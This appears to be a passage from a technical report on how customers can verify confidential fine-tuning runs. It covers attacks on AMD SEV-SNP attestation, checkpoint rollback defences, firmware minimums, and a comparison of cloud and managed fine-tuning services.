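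*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces the problem to a change in threat model. On an ordinary server, the owner trusts the BIOS and hypervisor, so letting them configure the interconnect is reasonable. SEV-SNP treats both as potentially hostile, but the Secure Processor still relied on the interconnect to deliver its data to the intended destination.

The group has published four attacks of this kind. Each could put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode, which gives the host access to its memory.

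In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) caused the Secure Processor to set up SEV-SNP incorrectly. Some of its writes never reached the table that records who may access each page of memory, but it continued as if they had. The host could then read and change a virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation report.

In *BreakFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) used the hypervisor to make the Secure Processor change protected settings that the hypervisor couldn't change directly. They forged attestation reports and enabled debug mode, and both attacks worked every time. AMD says the flaws could also let an attacker run code on the Secure Processor.

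*Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) showed that the chip did not guarantee that its Secure Processor would read current data. Processor cores keep recent data in caches, which the Secure Processor normally checks before reading memory. The attack made it skip this check and use stale data from memory. *Staleus* used the mismatch between cache and memory to forge the record that contains a virtual machine's policy and the contents of its attestation report.

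Schlüter and Shinde disagree with AMD about how hard Staleus is to carry out. They report a success rate of 100%, with no special program in the virtual machine. AMD's bulletin, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, states that an attacker needs precise timing and rates the severity at 4.0 out of 10. It mainly describes lost updates and corrupted data, so a customer who read only the bulletin might not realise that the attack also affects attestation.

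The newest of the four, *Mior* (2026), diverted the Secure Processor's data to a device under the attacker's control. Startup finished without errors but left important protections switched off. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes a test in which the team gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, so its signed reports described the wrong software. A second test, a debugging attack, succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. AMD's Ciphertext Hiding, which stops a host from reading encrypted memory, was on in both tests but did not prevent either attack.

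| Attack | Made public | Control needed | Processors | AMD's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | April 2026 | Hypervisor and BIOS | EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Sent to server makers November to December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | May 2026 | Hypervisor | Confirmed on Zen 4 and Zen 5; AMD also lists EPYC 7003 for one of the two flaws | Sent to server makers November to December 2025 |
| Staleus | June 2026 | Hypervisor | EPYC 8004, 9004 and 9005 | Sent to server makers November to December 2025 |
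| Mior | November 2026 | Hypervisor, BIOS and a PCIe device such as a graphics card | Confirmed on one Zen 5 chip; Zen 3 and Zen 4 possibly affected | Security firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 are successive generations of AMD processors. The EPYC 7003 series belongs to Zen 3, the 8004 and 9004 series to Zen 4, and the 9005 series to Zen 5. The dates are for server processors, and the embedded versions received or will receive their fixes later.

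All four attacks use only powers that SEV-SNP's threat model assumes a hostile host has. AMD treats interposer attacks as out of scope, but it has not excluded any of these four. It accepted BreakFAST and Staleus as within scope, and has issued or scheduled fixes for all four. The attacks support ANSSI's view that the technology is too weak against a determined administrator, at least on machines without the fixes.

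An operator that owns its servers controls the hypervisor and the BIOS, and a fine-tuning server already contains graphics cards. An operator that rents confidential virtual machines from a cloud company controls neither the hypervisor nor the BIOS, so it would need the company's help. An operator that rents a whole physical server can usually install its own hypervisor, which was enough for BreakFAST and Staleus, but may not be able to change the BIOS.

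The concentration on AMD doesn't mean that Intel's design is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study both, but found that Intel's interconnect checks were proprietary and undocumented. AMD's processors were easier to examine because AMD publishes more code and documentation. Staleus can't apply to TDX because TDX has no equivalent of the Secure Processor, but the *BreakFAST* team leaves open whether Intel has similar weaknesses. Kovacs (2026), in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday*, reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software in November.

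### Old checkpoints and datasets

Long training jobs save checkpoints so that a crash, or a forced restart in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, doesn't destroy days of work. Checkpoints are too large to keep in the processor, so the virtual machine encrypts them and gives them to the host to store. The host can't read them, or alter them without detection, but it chooses which checkpoint to return.

Suppose the 128-step job saves a checkpoint after steps 32, 64 and 96:

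$$c_j = \mathrm{Enc}_k(\theta_{32j},\, s_{32j},\, 32j), \qquad j = 1, 2, 3$$

Each file contains the weights, the optimizer state and the step number, encrypted under a key $k$ that only the measured software can use. When the machine restarts after step 96, the host returns $c_1$. The file decrypts correctly because the training program wrote it, and it contains no evidence that the later files $c_2$ and $c_3$ exist.

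The damage depends on how the operator designed the program. If the program reads the step number from the same file as the weights and uses a fixed seed and reproducible settings, it will repeat steps 33 to 128 and finish with the same weights, so the rollback only wastes time. If the program keeps the step number in a separate file, the host can return the current version of that file alongside the old weights. The program would then load the weights from step 32 and continue at step 97. The final weights would include only 64 updates, although the training log would show 128.

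If the run draws fresh random numbers after each restart, the host could repeat part of it several times and keep the version it prefers, even though every attempt followed the agreed code.

A dataset rollback is easier to detect than a checkpoint rollback. If the customer replaces a faulty file with a corrected one but the host still supplies the faulty version, the training manifest will contain the old file's hash, which won't match the hash of the customer's new copy. The customer has no copy of $\theta_{96}$ to compare with a checkpoint, so the program needs another way to recognise the latest checkpoint.

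One option is a monotonic counter, a number that can only increase. The program raises the counter each time it saves a checkpoint and writes the new number into the file. After a restart, it accepts only a checkpoint whose number equals the counter. The counter can't be stored on an ordinary disk, which the host controls, or in the virtual machine's own memory, which is lost in a restart. Some security chips contain suitable counters, but a job that moves to another server can't keep using a counter tied to the first.

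A crash can also separate the two updates. If the program raises the counter first and crashes before saving, no checkpoint matches. If it saves first and crashes before raising the counter, it may later write a second checkpoint with the same number, and the host can choose between them. An outside log avoids the second problem by storing the hash of one particular checkpoint:

$$L_j = H(L_{j-1} \,\|\, H(c_j))$$

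Each entry depends on all earlier ones, so nobody can remove or replace an entry without changing the latest value. After a restart, the program sends the log a nonce and receives a signed answer with the latest value. The nonce stops the host from replaying an old answer.

ROTE, which Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues published in 2017, spreads the counter over several machines with Intel SGX. Its design has to work even if $f$ of the machines are compromised and $u$ others can't be reached. It therefore uses $n$ machines and waits for $q$ of them to answer:

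$$n = f + 2u + 1, \qquad q = f + u + 1$$

Any two groups of $q$ machines share at least $2q - n = f + 1$ members. At most $f$ of those are compromised, so the next read includes at least one honest machine that received the latest update. To tolerate one compromised machine and one unreachable machine, ROTE needs four machines, three of which must respond. An update took one or two milliseconds over a local network.

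Nimble (Angel, Basu and colleagues, 2023) provides an external log for programs in confidential computing. The log is kept in ordinary cloud storage. Several small programs in separate TEEs store the hash of its latest entry, and a majority must confirm that hash before an application relies on it. The cloud company can replace these programs over time without losing the log's history.

Both systems assume that an attacker can't corrupt most of the machines that store the latest state. This is a poor assumption if the fine-tuning operator owns all of them, especially now that researchers have broken the integrity of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with cheap equipment. The log should therefore run on machines that a different company controls.

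No fine-tuning service is publicly known to use ROTE, Nimble or a similar system for its checkpoints. For a single job, the customer could keep track of the latest checkpoint instead. The measured program would send the customer a 32-byte hash after each checkpoint and ask for the latest hash after a restart. The manifest should also list every restart and the checkpoint the program resumed from. A job as short as the running example doesn't need checkpoints, because the operator can start again from the base model in about a minute.

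### Bit flips in GPU memory

Rowhammer attacks change data without writing to it. Heavy activity in one part of a memory chip disturbs neighbouring cells and flips bits. In 2025 Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto demonstrated such an attack, GPUHammer, on an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. A single flipped bit reduced an image model's accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%. A similar change during fine-tuning would make the steps claim false while leaving every software measurement correct. The attack needed a hostile program on the same GPU as the victim's, and turning on the card's error-correcting memory stopped the flips they found. The team saw no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. Newer data-centre GPUs such as the H100 have error correction built into their memory chips, which should make such attacks harder but not necessarily impossible.

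### Setting a minimum firmware version

When AMD or Intel fixes a flaw, a verifier can protect itself by rejecting reports from older firmware. This also defends against firmware rollback, in which a host reinstalls the vulnerable version. In the interconnect attacks that forge a measurement, the genuine Secure Processor still signs the report, which normally lists the real firmware version, so the verifier could detect the rollback. The defence fails if the attacker has stolen the secret behind the signing keys, as Shen and Qin did on EPYC Milan.

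AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the values a verifier should require to guard against the Fabricked attack. The security version of the SEV-SNP firmware must be at least 28 on the EPYC 8004 and 9004 series and at least 5 on the 9005 series. On the 7003 series it must be at least 29, and the attestation report must also show that a specific fix is active.

The other attacks are harder to rule out from a report. AMD (2026) originally listed minimum values for BreakFAST but removed them in September, and its bulletin on Staleus lists none. On the main affected processors, the fixes for these two attacks came in the same firmware packages as the fix for Fabricked. A report that meets the Fabricked minimum therefore suggests that the other fixes are present, but AMD doesn't present it as proof. A customer may have to ask the operator for the BIOS version, which an untrusted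 host could misstate.

AMD can give verifiers better evidence. *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes fixes for a physical attack outside AMD's threat model and lists a bit in the platform information that identifies the fix. If AMD added a similar bit for every serious flaw, customers could check for each fix without relying on the operator.

Strict firmware minimums can also exclude honest operators. AMD sends firmware to server makers, who prepare their own updates, and operators then have to install them and restart their machines. If a customer raises the minimum on the day of disclosure, it may reject an honest operator that is still waiting for its server maker. But until the customer raises it, a dishonest operator could forge reports that the customer will accept. For a valuable job, it is safer to postpone the run or move it to a machine with the fix.

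Requiring a minimum firmware version doesn't give comparable protection against DDRop. The memory encryption itself lacks freshness, and a newer firmware version doesn't rule out an interposer.

### Reports from before a disclosure

A report's signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw, but the customer has less reason to believe the report's contents. Suppose a customer received a fine-tuned model on October 1, 2025, with a report from an EPYC 9005 server running the latest firmware. The ETH Zurich group had told AMD about Fabricked in August and about BreakFAST and Staleus in September. AMD didn't send out the fixes until November 26, and the public first heard of Fabricked in April 2026. The customer could have done every check correctly in October and still missed a forgery.

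A customer's attestation report from a run in March 2026 also lost some of its value when Mior became public in November 2026. The server could already have had the fixes for the first three attacks, but Mior is a separate flaw that the Fabricked fix doesn't stop.

Both runs may still have been honest. The old report remains good evidence that an outsider without control of the hypervisor didn't replace the software, but it no longer rules out forgery by a host that controlled the hypervisor and knew of the flaw. That possibility is more worrying if the operator owned the server than if it rented a confidential virtual machine from an independent cloud company. A report that the customer received before the flaw was disclosed would have been harder to forge, because the forger would have had to discover the flaw independently or learn of it privately. After disclosure, a forger could use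 the published research to produce false evidence for a supposedly old run.

Customers should therefore keep the complete report, its certificates, the nonce, the event log and the training manifest, and record when they received them. If a service stores only the result "verified", customers can't use its records to check whether the firmware appears on a later list of vulnerable versions.

Updating the server doesn't make an old report more trustworthy, and a new report covers only what the server is running now. If the outcome matters enough, the customer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the old report, such as an exact repeat of the run if its settings were reproducible. If the operator kept the intermediate results that AFTUNE uses, the customer can instead check blocks of the original run in a TEE with current firmware, on a machine the operator doesn't control.

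## What fine-tuning customers can buy and verify today

In late 2026, a customer who wants a fine-tuned model has three options. It can rent a confidential machine and run its own training program there, pay a managed service that supplies attestation with the model, or use an ordinary managed service that supplies none.

| Question | Rented confidential machine | Managed service with attestation | Ordinary managed service |
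|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the measured code? | The customer, apart from firmware and drivers | The service, sometimes with a training script from the customer | The customer gets no measurement |
| Can the customer rebuild it from source? | Its own image, but not all the firmware | Only the parts the service has published | No |
| Does the evidence cover the GPU? | On most machines sold for this purpose | Yes, according to the sellers | No |
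| Is the dataset's hash in the evidence? | Only if the customer's program records it | Yes, according to the sellers | No |
| What does the customer receive? | The weights and all the logs | The weights or an adapter, with a signed record | The weights, an adapter or an endpoint |
| Who owns the machines? | Usually the cloud company | A cloud company, the service or independent owners | The service or its suppliers |

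### Renting a confidential machine

On a rented machine, the customer chooses the training program, so no service operator can substitute a different one. The customer can then use attestation for its intended purpose, checking that the cloud company hasn't interfered. However, the customer also has to do the engineering that a fine-tuning service would otherwise do.

Microsoft lists one type of confidential GPU machine for its Azure cloud, with an AMD processor that uses SEV-SNP and a single H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory. Google Cloud has two types, also with one GPU each. The first, generally available since July 2025, has an H100 and an Intel processor with TDX. The second followed in August 2026 and has an RTX PRO 6000 and an AMD processor. According to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, customers can't combine machines of either type into a cluster for larger jobs or attach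 TPUs, Google's own AI chips, to any confidential machine.

Training all the weights in the running example with AdamW takes more memory than the Azure machine's single GPU has. The weights and gradients take 16 gigabytes each, and AdamW stores two extra four-byte numbers per weight, which add another 64. The total is 96 gigabytes before counting activations. Training only an adapter, or using SGD instead of AdamW, takes much less.

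Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU* lists the H100 machine only as a spot machine, which Google can take back at short notice, or as a "flex-start" machine, which runs for at most seven days. A long job may therefore have to resume from a checkpoint, with the risk of rollback.

The two Google machines also produce different evidence. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* classes TDX as "hardware attested" because the TDX module takes and stores the measurements. The RTX PRO 6000 machine uses AMD SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. Google classes SEV as "software attested". On that machine, the AMD processor only encrypts memory, while the virtual firmware measures itself and a virtual TPM stores and signs the results. Google controls both the firmware and the TPM.

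A customer who distrusts Google should therefore choose the H100 machine. Google's own signature has an advantage for a customer who trusts Google but distrusts a fine-tuning operator that rents from it. The operator can't forge that signature with a key extracted from an Intel server in its own office.

The ETH Zurich attacks showed that someone who controls the hypervisor can forge a hardware report on AMD's SEV-SNP, contrary to Google Cloud's statement that hardware reports can't be forged this way. Google's GPU machines don't use SEV-SNP, but Azure's do, on one of the affected processor generations. Azure customers should at least require the minimum firmware version that AMD published for Fabricked.

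Customers can rebuild their own image but probably not the firmware beneath it. Google signs a statement for each version of its virtual firmware, and the customer can compare the hash in that statement with the launch measurement. A match shows that the firmware came from Google. KRAB Framework's *Platform Baselines*, an anonymous online rating of cloud platforms, lists Google's TDX firmware as closed source. If that is correct, nobody outside Google can rebuild it.

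In the setup instructions for Google's GPU machines, the customer starts a standard Ubuntu image, logs in remotely, installs the GPU drivers and restarts. This is reasonable for a customer preparing its own machine, but it would be a poor basis for a fine-tuning service because the operator could install an altered training program the same way without changing the launch measurement.

Attestation also needs maintenance. Google Cloud reported that from June 2025 attestation stopped working on confidential machines running two operating systems, and customers had to go back to earlier versions. That October, a firmware update changed the format of AMD's reports, which could break programs written to read the old format. In 2026 Google posted notices of two vulnerabilities in Intel's TDX firmware and one that affected AMD's SEV-SNP.

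Attestation on Amazon's cloud, AWS, relies throughout on AWS's own signature. Under the scheme in AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation*, the customer builds a machine image and calculates its reference values. The running machine produces an attestation document, and AWS's key service can withhold a decryption key unless the measurements in the document match those values. The AWS hypervisor signs the document, according to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*. Two registers for the early boot code, which AWS controls, have fixed values, so the customer learns nothing about that code from them.

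AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* includes its B200 and B300 machines among those that support this. AWS describes no GPU report as part of the scheme, so the customer has to trust AWS for the GPU as well. The scheme could still suit a fine-tuning operator that rents from AWS and wants to prove its honesty to customers. The operator would build an image with no remote access and publish the source, and AWS would in effect vouch for what the machine ran.

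Customers who need several GPUs in confidential mode can rent servers from Verda, a European cloud company, with eight B200s or eight B300s and AMD's SEV-SNP (*Confidential compute for sensitive AI workloads*). On demand, each B200 costs $9.32 an hour, or about $75 for the whole server. Training across several servers is still on the company's roadmap.

Verda provides separate attestations for the operating system, the CPU and the GPU, so the customer must check that all the evidence comes from one server. Verda correctly tells customers that someone who probes the memory bus gets only ciphertext, but TEE.fail recovered signing keys from such ciphertext on both Intel and AMD machines.

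| Machine | CPU protection | GPUs per machine | Who signs the CPU-side evidence | Is the GPU inside the protected boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | AMD SEV-SNP | One H100 | AMD processor | Yes |
| Google, A3 | Intel TDX | One H100 | Intel processor | Yes |
| Google, G4 | AMD SEV | One RTX PRO 6000 | Google's virtual TPM | Yes |
| Verda | AMD SEV-SNP | Eight B200s or B300s, or one RTX PRO 6000 | AMD processor | Yes |
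| AWS | AWS's own isolation | Depends on the type | AWS hypervisor | Not described |

### Phala's signed manifests

Phala, the company behind the dstack toolkit, sells a managed service called *Private Training*. It supports supervised fine-tuning, adapters and several other methods on H100 and H200 GPUs with Intel TDX, and customers can keep using common open-source training libraries. At the end of a run, they get a signed manifest close to the one described earlier. Phala shows an example for an adapter trained on Llama 3.1 8B.

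| Entry in the example manifest | Claim it can support | What the customer still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the "compose" file, which lists the containers to run | Code and settings | Whether the file identifies every container by its hash |
| Hashes of two datasets | Data | Whether the program used every example once and read nothing else |
| Name of the base model | Base model | Which weights the name refers to, since the entry has no hash |
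| Checksum of the model | Delivery | Whether the endpoint, if there is one, uses the same weights |
| Signature that leads back to Intel's root key | All of them | Whether someone has stolen an Intel key |

The example has no entry for the number of steps, so the claim about steps depends entirely on the training program. The compose file could fix the base model's hash indirectly, for instance if a container checks the weights when it loads them.

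According to Phala, the compose hash fixes the framework, the training script and the file of settings. The data owner encrypts its dataset with a key that depends on the same hash:

$$K = \mathrm{HKDF}(\text{root},\ \text{application},\ \text{compose hash},\ \text{owner})$$

The key service uses HKDF, a standard function for deriving keys from other values, to derive the key $K$ that decrypts the customer's examples. $K$ depends on the compose hash. If the operator changes the batch size, the hash changes, and the service derives a different key that can't decrypt the examples. A confidential virtual machine with the approved recipe gets the right key after its GPU passes a check.

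Phala describes the "root" in two ways, and each has a problem. In one description, it is the key service's root key, which data owners shouldn't have. In the other, it is the service's public key, so that owners can derive $K$ themselves. A public key isn't secret, and Phala registers the compose hash on a blockchain, so anybody could calculate $K$ if the application's and owner's identifiers are also public. Phala's sales page may simplify a sounder design. A customer should check the source code to see how $K$ is derived before uploading anything sensitive.

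In Phala's sample code, the customer's training script calls one function to decrypt the dataset and another to sign the manifest. The customer should find out whether the first function also hashes the examples as it decrypts them, or leaves that to the script.

Phala says three groups already use the service: a health technology company, four hospitals that study heart and kidney disease, and six banks that look for fraud. It names none of them, so outsiders can't confirm this. There is better evidence for dstack, the software the service runs on. Its source is public, and the security firm zkSecurity audited parts of it, including the program that handles requests for keys and attestation and the files that define the operating system image. The audit doesn't cover the training service built on dstack.

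TEE.fail broke the protection of applications on dstack, so a customer needs to know who owns the servers. Phala's description of the training service leaves this out.

### Super Protocol's marketplace

Super Protocol runs a marketplace where customers can lease a base model and fine-tune it on machines that belong to other people. NVIDIA's *Exploring the Case of Super Protocol with Self-Sovereign AI* describes a job in which the base model is proprietary and its owner charges by the hour. In outline, the job goes as follows:

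1. The model's owner and the customer encrypt their files and upload them to decentralised storage.
2. A smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) picks one or more machines that meet the job's requirements.
3. In a confidential virtual machine, a program called the trusted loader decrypts the files, compares their hashes with the expected values and starts the training program.
4. The training program produces a new layer for the base model, which goes to the customer's storage.

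The loader's attestation report is available on the blockchain. Before starting work, the loader requests a report from the GPU and includes that report and the loader's public key in the CPU's report. The owners of the model and the data can check the combined report before they hand over any keys. This links the two reports much as Secret Network's product does, but the customer still relies on the loader to use the GPU it checked.

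The loader's report also contains hashes of the models, datasets and programs, so the evidence covers the inputs well. NVIDIA doesn't mention a signed hash of the finished layer. Without one, the customer can't verify that the file in its storage came from the attested run, unless the training program links the two.

The training programs are open source. According to NVIDIA, the loader and the other supporting software were to become open source once Super Protocol had finished its test phase. Until the loader's code is released, a customer can compare its measurement with a published value but can't rebuild the loader from source.

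The weakest part of this arrangement is that independent providers own the machines and supply them for payment, in a system that NVIDIA compares to cryptocurrency mining. A network check confirms that each machine has a valid TEE and removes fraudulent providers, but a provider with a stolen Intel key could pass it. Owners of models and datasets can restrict a job to particular devices and locations, so a cautious customer would require machines in a data centre it trusts.

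Super Protocol also replaces a machine automatically if it goes offline. For a training run this means a restart on another provider's hardware.

A customer considering training records from EQTY Lab or Mithril Security, which developed the AICert tool, should ask whether the record covers the GPU and who holds the signing key.

### What ordinary services offer instead

Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker is a managed service for fine-tuning open-weight models. InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that Tinker handles scheduling, GPUs and checkpoints while the customer controls training through Python calls. The customer knows which batches it sent and in what order, but not what the service's GPUs did with them.

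Thinking Machines Lab's *Manage Checkpoints* describes how customers can download the tuned weights. The process uses "signed" web addresses, but the signature only authorises a download. The instructions don't mention a hash or attestation report.

The downloads still allow a limited audit. The customer can download the weights $\theta_t$ at any step it chooses to save. Tinker also saves the optimizer state $s_t$ for resuming a run, but doesn't include it in the download. Repeating a single step in the middle of the run requires both, so the customer would have to repeat the run from the base model on its own GPU and compare weights at each saved checkpoint. Without matching hardware and reproducible settings, the comparison would be rough. It would probably expose a run that skipped half its steps but could miss a small backdoor.

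The customer's main assurance is a contract. In its *Service Terms of Use* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab promises not to train its own models on customers' data. It also provides the service "as is" and accepts no liability in connection with the creation of fine-tuned models. The terms generally limit either side's liability to $100 or the last 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, so the limit for a customer whose only job cost $20 is $100.

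The limit doesn't apply to fraud or wilful misconduct. A company that deliberately trained on half the data and charged for all of it would presumably lose that protection. But the customer would have to prove the misconduct, and the contract doesn't give it the evidence to do so. Disputes go to confidential arbitration, so even a customer that won might not be able to warn others. That weakens Jin and colleagues' argument that a single detection would ruin a dishonest operator. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms, since a separate enterprise agreement overrides the standard one.

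Where US privacy law requires it, Thinking Machines Lab lets customers take reasonable steps to check how it uses personal data. This right concerns misuse of that data and doesn't clearly extend to checking the training steps. The company also says that some or all of the service may run on other companies' infrastructure. If it added attestation, running on hardware held by another company would make it harder for Thinking Machines to carry out a physical attack.

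OpenAI, which is closing its fine-tuning service, publishes detailed rules for handling customers' data. By default, it doesn't train its models on data sent through its API. It keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days and fine-tuning job data until the customer deletes it, and it doesn't offer zero data retention for fine-tuning. OpenAI also cites encryption and a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside auditor examines a company's security controls.

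These assurances mostly concern secrecy. A SOC 2 auditor might find that OpenAI restricts who can read customers' files, which makes tampering by an employee less likely, but the auditor doesn't rerun anyone's training job. The retained job data could help in a dispute, although OpenAI produces and stores it.

Fireworks makes similar promises in *Secure Training*. It says it never uses customers' training data for its own or shared models, and it explains what data it keeps and how customers can delete it.

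### What attested inference services publish

Some practices of companies that sell attested inference would also help fine-tuning customers. Tinfoil, for example, gives customers software that checks the service at every connection. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* explains that the software compares the attestation with measurements in public transparency logs, for both the open-source code and the model's weights.

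Nobody can remove an entry from such a log unnoticed. If an operator prepares a dishonest image for one customer, that customer's software will reject it unless its measurement is in the log. If the operator logs the measurement, other people can see it and ask for the image's source code.

Phala's instructions for inference are also more specific than its description of training. The customer's program sends a fresh nonce, verifies the TDX report, recalculates a runtime register from the event log and checks the compose hash. It then accepts only a connection that uses a key from the verified report. Phala also supplies a signed receipt for each answer. It warns that inspecting these documents with general-purpose tools doesn't verify them. Such checks can still have gaps, as Sardar and colleagues' analysis of relay attacks on Meta's WhatsApp system showed.

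Google Cloud's *From clicks to clusters* refers to an independent evaluation of Google's Confidential Space product by NCC Group, a security company. A fine-tuning service could usefully commission the same kind of review of its training image and publish the image's measurement with the results.

Phala and Super Protocol already put some of their training evidence on blockchains, which are public and hard to alter. A public record is less useful for training than for inference. Thousands of people may use the same inference image, so one researcher who inspects it can protect all of them. But a training recipe may belong to a single customer, and other people may have no reason to look at its hash. A public log could be more useful if a service used one training image for every customer and kept each job's settings in the manifest. Researchers could then inspect the image once for everyone,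 and each customer would only need to check its own settings and data.
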